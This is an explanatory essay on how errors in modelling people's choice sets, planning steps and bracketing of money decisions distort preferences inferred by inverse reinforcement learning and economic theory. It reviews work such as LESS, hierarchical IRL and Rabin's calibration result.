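To measure similarity, Bobu and colleagues describe each route by numerical features, such as its length or its distance from an object. Two routes with the same features have the highest similarity, and similarity falls as the features diverge. A number called the bandwidth sets how quickly it falls.

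Someone still has to choose the features, and LESS's predictions depend on that choice. In the experiment, all four good routes had the same length and avoided the obstacle. If these were the only features, LESS would treat the four routes as copies and divide all their weights by 4. That would change nothing, so LESS would predict 23%, like the standard model. To get 47.5%, Bobu and colleagues had to treat the three right-hand routes as a group and the left route as separate. They did so because people seem to group routes by side even when they don't care which side they take. The features people use to judge whether alternatives are similar can therefore differ from the features they have preferences about.

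The probabilities LESS assigns also depend on its bandwidth. Suppose all four routes are equally good, the right-hand routes lie 1 unit from one another and the left route lies 4 units from each of them. With a bandwidth of 1, LESS gives the left route a probability of 42%. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the probability is 25% because every route counts as unique. With a bandwidth of 10, it is 26% because all four count as similar. Bobu and colleagues use a statistical rule to choose the bandwidth from a sample of routes, but the rule relies on distances between features, which depend on the features the designer included and their units.

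Bobu and colleagues also tested LESS with an observer that lacked some of the features. They simulated people who grouped routes partly by position, but the observer had no information about position. LESS still recovered the simulated people's rewards better than the standard model did. They caution that a missing feature could in principle make every route distinct to the person, in which case the standard model might do better. A missing feature could also be social. For example, a system that records only amounts of money would treat a $200 gift and a $200 loan as copies.

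The choice set can depend on chance. In another experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. An arm can move in too many ways to list, so the program compared each demonstration with a random sample of movements. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 movements, and found that the same demonstration could lead to different conclusions depending on the sample. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the standard model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers combined all 12 people's demonstrations, however, the standard model was more consistent at the smallest sample size.

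Economists have an older remedy, the nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden published in 1978. The observer sorts the alternatives into groups, or nests, and the model predicts a choice of nest and then a choice within it. As with LESS, the designer has to decide which alternatives belong together. Each nest has its own rationality parameter, β_nest. Splitting an alternative into k equal copies within a nest shifts the inferred difference by (ln k)/β_nest, which shrinks as β_nest grows. Taken at face value, the 41% who went left correspond to about a quarter of the full shift the standard model predicts. With so few people, though, the data are compatible with anything from no shift to the full shift.

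An observer can instead try to learn from people's choices which alternatives are similar. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a model in which each alternative has a random value, and the values of related alternatives can rise and fall together. They proved that comparisons between pairs of alternatives can't reveal these relationships. If people are evenly divided over every pair of films, for example, the data look the same whether or not the fans of one film also like another. Asking people to choose the best of three provides enough information to identify them.

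On real film ratings, the method found strong links between *Spider-Man* and *Spider-Man 2* and between the two volumes of *Kill Bill*. For a two-item sushi menu, the standard model recommended fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, while the new one recommended sea urchin and tuna, because a second dish adds little if it appeals to the same people as the first. The new model predicted individual choices only slightly better than the standard one. It started from a list of separate films and dishes, so the question of whether paying in $20 notes and paying in $50 notes are two alternatives or one did not arise.

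Pairwise comparisons are also the usual data for training language models on human preferences. Pitis recommends nested models for this purpose and knew of no work that had developed them as of July 2026. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows in a simulation that a third response can reverse the result of such training even if it isn't a near-copy of another response. When the data covered only responses R and B, the trained model almost always gave B, which the majority preferred. After the researchers added a third response, G, the model almost always gave R. The reversal came from how the training combined conflicting preferences.

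### Alternatives the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes someone buying peanuts. The shop sells a cheap pack in dull packaging and an expensive pack with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the shopper's real choice set contained only the flashy pack, the probability of choosing it was 1 whatever they wanted, so the purchase is no evidence of their taste in packaging.

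The researchers classify such errors by comparing the choice set that the robot assumes with the person's real one, and by asking whether the best alternative in the two sets combined was available to the person. If the person chooses something outside the assumed set, the robot can detect the mistake and should fall back on some safe behaviour. The classification covers the errors that are harder to detect.

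To compare the classes, the researchers simulated people who had to cross a grid containing lava. For each class, they generated 24 pairs of choice sets, six on each of four grids. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their real set. The researchers then measured the robot's *regret*, which is how much true reward it loses by reasoning from the assumed set instead of the real one.

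| Class | Assumed set compared with the real one | Where the best alternative is | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller, and contained in it | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger, and contains it | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlaps with it | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger, and contains it | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlaps with it | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

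A negative number means that the wrong choice set happened to help. The median regret was zero in every class, because the error was often too small to change what the robot did. The mean for B3 is high because of a few cases with very large regret, the worst being 24.7. The highest regret in B2 was 1.6.

The opposite results for A1 and A2 follow from a theorem. If the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain. If both orders are equally likely, the losses and gains cancel and the expected regret is zero. Either error can still do harm in a particular case. In these simulations, A1 tended to make the robot overconfident and A2 underconfident. Real designers may also make one of the errors much more often than the other.

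B3 is dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst alternative in the set the robot assumes. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set leaves out the worse route and includes several shorter routes with less lava. The robot therefore infers that the person likes long walks and lava, when they actually dislike both.

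The researchers also tested an error that people might plausibly make. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, because "goal" can mean "end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot interpreted this as rejecting the safer route. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2.

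*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* suggests that designers err towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But the peanuts and the goal test are both cases of B2, in which the assumed set is already too large. A longer list is also likely to contain more near-copies, and under noisy rationality each one shifts the inferred preference. A designer who follows the advice therefore needs evidence about what the person noticed and a way to discount similar alternatives.

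Later work has looked at what people notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver who pays more attention to some objects on the road than to others. The researchers generated 100 drives in one simple scenario, then searched for the reward function, β, discount rate and rate of random choices that best explained them. Even the best combination did not capture the driver's behaviour, because standard IRL assumes that the driver takes everything into account.

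The opposite mistake is to assume that the person knew less than they did. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may omit things a doctor could see at the bedside. A good treatment decision can then look like a poor one, and the inferred reward can be misleading. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal.

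### How much can a small error matter?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied the general case of mistakes about how preferences lead to behaviour. They measured the error in an inferred reward function from 0, where it ranks every policy in the same order as the person's true reward function, to 1, where it ranks them in the opposite order. Two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart.

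| What the observer gets wrong | How large the error can be | Does the result apply to a wrong list of actions? |
|---|---|---|
| The person's policy, by any amount | Almost 1 | Only if the list is right and the observer mislabels some of the actions |
| The discount rate, by any amount | About 0.5 or more | No |
| The transition function, by any amount | About 0.5 or more | Partly, if the list includes something the person could not really do |
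| The rationality parameter β | 0 | No |

When a person is almost indifferent, a small mistake about the policy can reverse the inferred preference. If β is 1 and a person prefers left by 0.01 units, they go left 50.25% of the time. If they prefer right by the same amount, they go left 49.75% of the time. Mislabelling one journey in a hundred could therefore be enough to reverse the inference. In the longer paper described in the first section, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice.

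The discount rate causes a different problem. Suppose the observer assumes that people value a reward 10% less for each step they wait. Consider a reward function that gives 90 units for entering a room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. The penalty is worth 90 units at the time of entry, so the two cancel, and the observer can't tell from behaviour whether the person has this reward function or one that ignores the room. If the true rate is 9%, the penalty is worth 91 units at entry, and each visit results in a net loss of 1 unit. Multiplying the reward and the penalty by 1,000 raises that loss to 1,000 units, and the observer still can't detect it.

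Skalse and Abate keep the lists of states and actions fixed, so none of their theorems directly covers an observer who lists the wrong actions. But some errors in the choice set can be expressed as errors in the transition function. In the peanuts example, the robot assumes that the person could have reached for the cheap pack, which wasn't possible for someone who hadn't noticed it. Skalse and Abate cite the examples of Freedman and colleagues as a reason to expect mistakes about transitions to matter.

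Near-copies also fit Skalse and Abate's framework if the observer uses the more detailed list and the person thinks in groups. A person who follows LESS and sees three right-hand routes as one behaves exactly like a noisily rational person whose reward for each of those routes is lower by (ln 3)/β. Skalse and Abate's general theorem shows that the standard model is robust to such a change only if the change is small compared with the person's preferences. If β is 1, the shift of 1.1 would barely affect a preference of 20 units for the right but would reverse a preference of half a unit. If the observer's list is less detailed than the person's, the theorem doesn't apply because the observer's set of actions is different.

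These are worst-case results, in which a single bad reward function is enough to make a model fail the test. Ordinary errors may do less damage. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them. Errors may do more damage with motor records, in which the alternatives form a continuum. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a 2023 proof that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The paper proposes learning the model of behaviour from data instead of assuming one, which requires examples of people whose rewards the observer already knows.

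## What goes wrong when people plan in larger steps than the model assumes?

An observer who lists the right alternatives can still miscount how many times the person chose among them. Suppose someone decides once to pursue A rather than B, then carries out A in ten steps. Let β be 1, and compare two reward functions: "prefers A", in which A is worth 1 unit more than B, and "prefers B", in which A is worth 1 unit less. The probability of choosing A is 0.73 under "prefers A" and 0.27 under "prefers B", so one decision favours "prefers A" by a factor of e, or about 2.7 to 1. If the observer treats each step as a new decision between A and B, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. An observer who started out undecided would be 73% sure that the person prefers A after counting one decision, but 99.995% sure after counting ten.

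The larger figure assumes that before every step the person compares A and B again, treats the choice as final, and can switch without penalty. The ten pushes of the stone gave only 83 to 1 because in that calculation the person could put off stopping until later. Adding a penalty for switching reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If giving up A after the first step carries a penalty of 2 units, the probability of carrying on is 0.95 under "prefers A" and 0.73 under "prefers B". The ten steps then favour "prefers A" by about 29 to 1, but the right figure is still 2.7 to 1 if the person never thought about B again.

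Ordinary IRL is prone to this mistake because its likelihood includes a separate factor for every recorded action, even when the person made no decision at that moment.

Counting too many decisions exaggerates a preference the person really has, but planning in large steps can also lead an observer to infer a preference the person doesn't have. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city who considers only walking or taking a taxi, because both have worked well before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but it doesn't occur to them. If they take the taxi, ordinary IRL compares the ride with everything they could physically have done, so it may conclude that they like sitting in taxis.

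### What is a skill?

Cundy and Filan model the person as choosing among skills. They use a definition that Sutton, Precup and Singh published in 1999, in which a skill has three parts:

- a set of states in which the person can start it
- a policy, which gives the person's action in each state while the skill is running
- a termination function, which gives the probability that the skill ends in each state the person reaches.

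Taking a taxi to work is a skill that someone can start on any street where taxis stop. Its policy covers hailing the taxi, giving the address and paying, and the skill ends at the office door. A single action also fits the definition, as a skill that always ends after one step. Ordinary IRL is therefore the special case in which people have only one-step skills.

The person chooses among skills by the same noisy-rationality formula, with a skill o in place of the action a. Q(s, o) is the expected total reward from carrying out the skill and then choosing further skills in the same noisy way. The person doesn't choose again until the skill ends, so a ten-step skill contributes one choice to the likelihood.

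### Adding up every possible sequence of skills

The observer sees the person's actions but not the skills behind them. The same ten actions could come from one long skill, ten single actions or a mixture, so Cundy and Filan's algorithm considers every possibility:

1. At the first recorded state, the program finds every skill that the person could have started there and that could have produced the next action or run of actions.
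2. It moves to the state where each of those skills would have ended and searches again, until it has sequences that cover the whole record.
3. For each sequence, it multiplies the probability that the person would choose those skills by the probability that the skills would produce exactly the recorded actions.
4. It adds up the results for all the sequences.

In symbols:

P(actions | R) = Σ P(actions | skill sequence) × P(skill sequence | R)

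Bayes' rule then turns this likelihood into a belief about R, as in ordinary Bayesian IRL.

The ten-step example shows the effect of the sum. Suppose the person can start by choosing A as one skill, B as one skill, or a single step of either. If they take a single step of A, they choose between A and B again before each of the other nine steps.

| How the person produced the ten steps | Probability under "prefers A" | Probability under "prefers B" |
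|---|---|---|
| One skill | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| Ten separate decisions | 0.022 | 0.000001 |
| Total | 0.387 | 0.134 |

The totals favour "prefers A" by 2.9 to 1, close to the ratio for one decision. Someone who prefers B would almost never choose A ten times in a row, but they might choose it once and then follow a routine.

The model can also explain why the person took a taxi instead of cycling. If cycling across the city isn't one of their skills, they have to assemble the trip from single actions and could go wrong at each one. With a 90% chance of getting each of ten actions right, they would complete the plan only 35% of the time. Taking a taxi is then weak evidence that they dislike cycling or enjoy taxis.

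### What happened when the observer allowed for skills

In their first experiment, Cundy and Filan simulated a taxi driver on a 5-by-5 grid. The driver gains 20 units for delivering a passenger and loses 1 for each move, except that up to five cells are free to enter, perhaps because the driver enjoys those roads. The observer must infer which cells are free. The driver has skills for reaching particular cells near the landmarks where passengers get in and out. For instance, a driver who knows the way to work might reach the landmark next door by driving to work and then moving one cell west. An observer who assumes that the driver planned every move must find another explanation for the detour, such as a free cell along the route.

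When the hierarchical observer knew the driver's skills, it remained confident in the true reward function as it saw more trips. The ordinary observer became more certain with each trip that the true function was wrong, because the trips repeated the same detours.

Cundy and Filan then withheld the driver's skills from the hierarchical observer, which considered every set of up to three skills, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks (697 sets in all). After five trips it gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while ordinary IRL gave it less than 0.03. This was a favourable test, because the simulated driver planned exactly as the model assumes and the observer had the right β. The result shows how much less accurate inference can be when it ignores skills that people have, but it isn't evidence that people plan this way.

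Cundy and Filan took their human data from Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Given a player's first few clicks, the program had to tell the true target from a random page the same distance from the player's current page, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ordinary IRL averaged 62% accuracy, and the model with skills averaged 66%.

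The skills in this model led to the pages that players visited most often, beginning with United States, Europe and United Kingdom. The model fitted the games best with about 150 skills. Cundy and Filan find it reasonable that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly. That may be so, but the program gave every player the same skills, and popular pages also tend to have many links, so a player could click on United States because it leads almost anywhere, without having planned to go there. The researchers also left out games in which the player used the back button, which removed some of the clearest signs of a change of plan.

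The experiments by Chan and colleagues, reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), include a simulated person who plans no more than four steps ahead. This person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because a reward at the top is too far away to consider. An observer who assumes full planning concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. Across the experiments, wrong assumptions like this one impaired the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

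Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also show that a small error in the model of a person can ruin the inference. But they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those conditions, even a rough list of someone's skills could be useful.

### Why the number of skill sequences grows exponentially

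If any run of consecutive actions could be a skill, a record of n actions can be divided into skills in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because there may or may not be a boundary between each action and the next. That is 512 ways for ten actions and 524,288 for twenty. The number of possible skill sequences is higher still when several skills could explain the same run. Cundy and Filan dropped Wikispeedia games of more than 20 steps because they were too hard to compute. They considered discarding improbable sequences early, but noted that a designer would need to be very confident in the model of human behaviour to do this safely.

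A program can find the total probability of all the sequences without listing each one. In this model, the choice of skill depends only on the current state, so the program could keep one running total for each recorded state. For 20 actions and 150 skills, that would take at most 31,500 terms. The shortcut would fail if people's choices also depended on effects of their earlier actions that the state didn't record. For example, someone might take a taxi because a long walk had tired them, but the state might not include tiredness.

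The problem is harder when the skills are unknown. A grid of 25 cells with four possible moves in each has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, fixed policies, and any collection of them could be the driver's skills. Cundy and Filan's experiment was manageable because they had narrowed the possible collections down to 697. They say their method would not scale to 150 unknown skills.

### Is a detour a habit or a goal?

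*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) divides behaviour by subgoals, the things a person has to achieve on the way to a destination. In the experiment, a worker crosses a warehouse containing nine items and delivers those on a list. The worker may also pick up an unlisted item if it doesn't make the route longer. Twenty-nine people looked at eight routes for each of 22 jobs and inferred how many lists the job had and which items were on each.

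The model assumes that the worker pursues each subgoal in turn with noisy rationality. If an item lies on a shortest route to the destination, the worker may have collected it only because it was on the way. A detour to reach it is much stronger evidence that it was on the list. The model also considers which routes share a list. A new route can start a new list or share an existing one, which is more probable if many earlier routes already share it.

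The model's answers correlated with people's answers at 0.973, compared with 0.644 for an otherwise similar model that analysed each route separately. Nakahashi and colleagues then simulated a helper that watched a worker set off, guessed which items were on the list and fetched one of them. After seeing a few earlier routes, the helper did almost as well as one that knew all the lists.

Cundy and Filan point out that the subgoal model treats the hierarchy as part of the task, while their skill model treats it as a shortcut that makes planning easier. The two models can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same detour. If a driver goes past their workplace on the way to a landmark, we would infer from the subgoal model that they had something to do at work, and from the skill model that they know that route best. Showing the driver a direct road would help distinguish these explanations,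 because it would give them a reason to change their route if they were relying on a familiar one, but not if they had to stop at work.

Even a correct list of subgoals is weak evidence of how much the person values them. The warehouse's scheduler chose the lists, so a worker who goes out of their way for item 5 may have no interest in it. Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the probability of a sequence of subgoals doesn't depend on how efficient it is compared with the alternatives. Inferring preferences would require adding that comparison.

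### Do later methods find the person's own units?

An early method, *HIRL* (2016), inferred the structure of a task from demonstrations that varied in timing and position. Several later methods learn skills mainly for robots to use. In *oIRL*, Venuto, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020) learn skills and rewards together, then test whether they still work when the environment changes. In *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) learn two levels of policy from demonstrations not divided into subtasks. They warn that an earlier method could collapse into a single policy for the whole task, especially when the subtasks were unlabelled.

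These tests reward skills that help a robot perform well. A robot might do best by switching to a new skill every time its grip changes, even though the cook it learned from thought only of making a salad dressing.

Chen and colleagues also drop the rules about where skills can start and end, as does *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Instead, a neural network selects a skill at every step based on the current state and the previous skill. It can select the same skill repeatedly, so skills can still last many steps. But this approach no longer distinguishes someone who carried on without thinking from someone who reconsidered and made the same choice again. This difference doesn't matter for a robot, but it matters for preference inference because only the person who reconsidered has provided new evidence. An observer who counted every selection as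 a decision would again be assuming free switching.

People also act as if they value the subgoal they are pursuing. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) describes a training method in which the lower level of a program receives a "pseudo-reward" for progress towards its subgoal, separate from the reward for the whole task. Someone running for a bus similarly acts as if being at the bus stop were worth a great deal, although they would happily skip it if a friend offered them a lift. A reward function inferred from the run alone could wrongly treat being at the bus stop as valuable in itself.

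*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) infers a separate reward function for each of several intentions. A small neural network estimates from the record which intention is active at each step. The program then fits each reward function to the steps that probably belong to that intention, and repeats the process. The paper applies this method to ten thirsty mice exploring a maze of 127 locations in the dark. With three intentions, the program found one for seeking water, one for going home and one for exploring. Switches between intentions coincided with visits to the water port and the home area, which is some evidence that the mice had these intentions.

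The results were less clear for recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The model predicted new recordings better with every intention the researchers added, up to the maximum of six. Sheng and colleagues presented four (approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling) because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. This is sensible for making a readable chart, but it means that the researchers' judgement, rather than the fit to the data, determined how coarse the units were. The model also treats every step within an intention as a noisily rational choice, so if a mouse decides once to get water and takes 30 steps to reach it, the model still counts 30 choices.

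Designers can also supply the large steps themselves. In *SPLASH!* (2025), people demonstrate a game of capture the flag by choosing among skills that the researchers have already defined. Their decisions are easier to count because they have to act through those skills, but they might not have divided the game that way on their own. For driving, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a hierarchical method that learns one reward function for drivers' intentions and another for their trajectories.

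*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) takes a more flexible approach, representing each possible intention as a short Python program that can include subgoals, an order for the steps and physical constraints. The system evaluates each program by estimating how likely a planner with limited abilities would be to produce the demonstration if it had that intention. These programs could represent a person's plan in more detail than a fixed list of skills, but several programs might explain the same demonstration equally well.

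| Method | What the researchers compared the results with | Does it recover the person's own units? |
|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Filan | The target pages in Wikispeedia | Possibly, but the same skills had to fit every player |
| Nakahashi and colleagues | Other people's judgements about the worker | It recovers the units that observers see |
| Venuto and colleagues | Performance in changed environments | Only useful units, as far as the test shows |
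| Chen and colleagues | Performance in robot control | Only useful units, as far as the test shows |
| *SPLASH!* | The overall strategy of the people demonstrating | It uses the designers' units, which people had to adopt |
| Sheng and colleagues | New recordings, and events in the maze | Probably for the mice, but less clearly for the people |

### Plans inside other plans

Most of the skills in these experiments are short, but people also follow plans that last for years. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the biggest way people depart from rationality is that they always choose within "a whole hierarchy of commitments". For example, he was answering questions because he had agreed to record a podcast, which he did because he had written a book. A perfectly rational agent would choose the signals to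 send to some 600 muscles that give the best result for the rest of time. Nobody can solve that problem, so people make commitments that leave them with only a few alternatives to consider.

Russell could have taken out his phone during the interview and started trading shares. He says it would be silly to ask why he didn't, but reasonable to ask why he answered a question one way rather than another. An observer who recorded one action per second would count 3,600 choices of talking over trading in an hour and infer a very strong preference for talking, even though Russell may never have considered trading.

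Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, says people are nearly always in some "deeply nested plan". He was writing the summary because it was part of a newsletter, which was itself part of other plans, and he wasn't considering whether to become a fireman instead. He says the connection to his preferences is "very far up" in these plans.

People's behaviour is still informative when they are following a plan. Russell's choice of words is evidence of what he wanted listeners to understand, even if it reveals little about whether he would rather be trading shares. People also reconsider their commitments from time to time. Someone who goes to work on 700 mornings and turns down three other jobs has clearly decided to stay three times, and the 700 mornings may add very little to that evidence.

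The same description can also be an action in one plan and the goal of another. In the forum post *Hierarchical planning*, "go to the store" is an action in a plan to get groceries and the goal of a more detailed plan that begins with putting on shoes. In the post, a plan of type A can also call for one of type B, and vice versa. A model with one fixed level of skills above one level of actions can't fully represent these relationships.

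Russell recalls a program called the Unix Consultant, which helped people manage their computer files. If someone asked it to free some disk space, it had to infer the unstated plan behind the request. Deleting everything would satisfy the request but ruin that plan, because the person presumably needed most of the files. An observer of Maya's bank transfer has a similar problem. The decision that best shows how much she cares about her brother may be the promise, which she made before the log began, and by the time she opens the app she may only be deciding whether to break it.

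## Does it matter whether money choices are read one at a time or together?

Maya's promise and her payment may be days apart, and an observer has to decide whether to read them as one choice or two. Economists call this grouping *bracketing*. People who bracket narrowly treat each choice as if it were the only one, while people who bracket broadly treat several choices as one larger choice. If the observer groups the choices differently from the person who made them, the inferred preference can be wrong by a factor of thousands. Choices about money show this clearly because the amounts can be added up.

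### The bet that Samuelson's colleague refused

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 for a correct call and losing $100 for a wrong one. One colleague refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would play if Samuelson let him make a hundred such bets.

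A hundred bets would almost certainly have made him money. If he won W of them, his total in dollars would be:

200W − 100(100 − W) = 300W − 10,000

This is positive if he wins 34 or more, so he loses money overall only if he wins 33 or fewer. The average number of wins is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, which puts 33 more than three standard deviations below the average. The exact probability is:

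P(W ≤ 33) = Σ C(100, w) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00044

Here C(100, w) is the number of ways to win exactly w of the hundred tosses, and the sum runs from w = 0 to w = 33. The result is about 1 in 2,300. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, gives the same figure and puts the chance of losing more than $1,000 at 1 in 62,000. The average gain is $5,000.

Samuelson nevertheless thought his colleague was inconsistent. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the hundred tosses. He would then want to stop before the last toss, whatever had happened so far, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. The same reasoning applies to the 99th toss, then the 98th, and so on back to the first. In a footnote, Samuelson warns that the argument can fail if winning would make the person rich enough to accept a single bet. He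 thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which would have divided the risk instead of adding to it.

Suppose an observer watches someone refuse the $200 bet once a day for a hundred days and wants to know how much that person minds losing money. The observer assumes the person values each dollar gained at 1 and each dollar lost at −λ. If the person considered each day separately, the refusals imply that 100λ exceeds 200, so λ is greater than 2. If the person considered the total over all hundred days, they preferred no bets to a hundred. The winning totals add about $5,000 to the average result and the losing totals subtract only about 15 cents, so λ would have to be greater than about 33,000.

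### What refusing a small bet implies about wealth

The standard economic theory of risk uses an even broader bracket. It describes each outcome as the person's total lifetime wealth and assumes people maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. On this theory, people avoid risk because an extra dollar matters less to them when they are richer.

Rabin worked out what this theory implies about someone who refuses a small bet at every level of wealth. Every bet in the table has a 50% chance of each result.

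| Small bet the person refuses | Larger bet they must also refuse |
|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $101 | Lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | Lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | Lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $200 | Lose $200 or gain $20,000 |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | Lose $20,000 or gain any sum |

Many people would refuse the small bets, but hardly anyone would refuse the large ones. Rabin's result holds for any utility function in which more money is always better and each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before.

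He illustrates the reasoning with someone who refuses to risk $10 to gain $11:

1. At wealth W, the next $11 are worth no more to this person than the last $10. On average, each of the next 11 dollars is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 10.
2. Since dollars never become more valuable as wealth grows, the dollar at W + 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at W − 10.
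3. The person also refuses the bet when their wealth is W + 21. By the same argument, the dollar at W + 32 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at W + 11, and so about 5/6 as much as the dollar at W − 10.
4. Repeating the argument at higher levels of wealth makes each further dollar worth less.

The value of an extra dollar has to fall faster than these steps suggest. Rabin calculates that the dollar at W + 880 is worth at most 1/2,000 as much as the dollar at W − 10. At that rate, even an enormous prize adds too little value to make up for the risk of a moderate loss.

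If Samuelson's colleague would keep refusing the bet as he lost money, the same theory implies that the value he places on a dollar rises by at least 62% with every $100 lost, assuming a steady rate. At 62%, he would value a dollar about 800 billion billion times as much if he were $10,000 poorer.

Rabin shows that the argument holds even if someone refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth, which matters because a billionaire might well accept it. If someone refuses to risk $100 to gain $105 whenever they have less than $350,000, then at $340,000 they must also refuse a bet with a 50% chance of gaining $635,670 and a 50% chance of losing $4,000.

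Samuelson concluded that his colleague was wrong to want the hundred bets, while Rabin concludes that the theory is wrong about why people refuse a single bet. Rabin's conclusion is more useful for preference inference, because a program that attributed the colleague's refusal to how he values wealth would predict that he would turn down offers he would almost certainly take.

The calibration result depends on describing outcomes as total wealth. In step 3, the second refusal provides new information because it concerns a different part of the same scale, from W + 11 to W + 32. If the observer instead describes outcomes as changes from what the person has now, both refusals have the same description, which is that the person won't risk losing $10 to gain $11. The observer then learns nothing from the second refusal about how much the person values larger gains, so the argument can't get beyond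 step 2.

### Do people value gains and losses instead?

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains and losses from their current position, and that they are loss averse, meaning losses affect them more than gains of the same size. Someone who weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.5) refuses Samuelson's single bet because the possible loss counts as 250 and the possible gain as 200. The same person accepts the chance to gain $20,000 or lose $200, since the loss counts as 500, and also accepts the hundred bets if they consider the total. Rabin favours this explanation.

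James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj defended expected utility on similar grounds. According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, they replied that the problem arises only when expected utility is applied to wealth, not income. Abandoning expected utility may not be enough to solve the problem, because *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* shows that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to many alternative theories.

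An observer who describes outcomes as gains and losses instead of wealth must still decide when to add them up. Loss aversion predicts that the colleague will refuse when judging each toss separately and accept when judging the total after a hundred. Similarly, the observer must choose whether to measure income over a day, a month or a year.

Rabin describes how Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler used this point to explain why investors seem to demand a surprisingly large extra return for holding shares, given their risk. Benartzi and Thaler argued that a plausible amount of loss aversion could explain this if investors judged their gains and losses once a year, even when investing for much longer. An observer who assumed that the same investors looked only at the final result would have to infer much stronger loss aversion.

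### How experiments tell narrow from broad bracketing

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman devised a pair of choices that can reveal narrow bracketing. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), repeated the experiment with small sums of real money. They told people to read both choices before making either, and that their gains and losses would be added together:

- **First choice:** A is a sure gain of £2.40. B is a 25% chance of gaining £10 and a 75% chance of gaining nothing.
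- **Second choice:** C is a sure loss of £7.50. D is a 75% chance of losing £10 and a 25% chance of losing nothing.

Someone who plays safe with gains but gambles to avoid a loss will choose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10p better in either case. Nobody who wants more money and considers the total should choose A and D, unless a finer description of the outcomes gives them some other reason.

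Rabin and Weizsäcker also asked some people to choose directly among the four combinations, with the amounts already added up.

| Who chose, and for what stakes | How the choices appeared | Number of people | Share choosing A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | Two separate choices | 53 | 28% |
| Laboratory, small imaginary stakes | Two separate choices | 44 | 34% |
| Laboratory, large imaginary stakes | Two separate choices | 48 | 54% |
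| Laboratory, small real stakes | Four combinations | 45 | 0% |
| US survey, large imaginary stakes | Two separate choices | 88 | 66% |
| US survey, large imaginary stakes | Four combinations | 86 | 6% |

The large drop when people saw the combinations is strong evidence that many of them had not added up the amounts. The drop was less clear in another survey problem, where 29% still chose the worse combination when they could see the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

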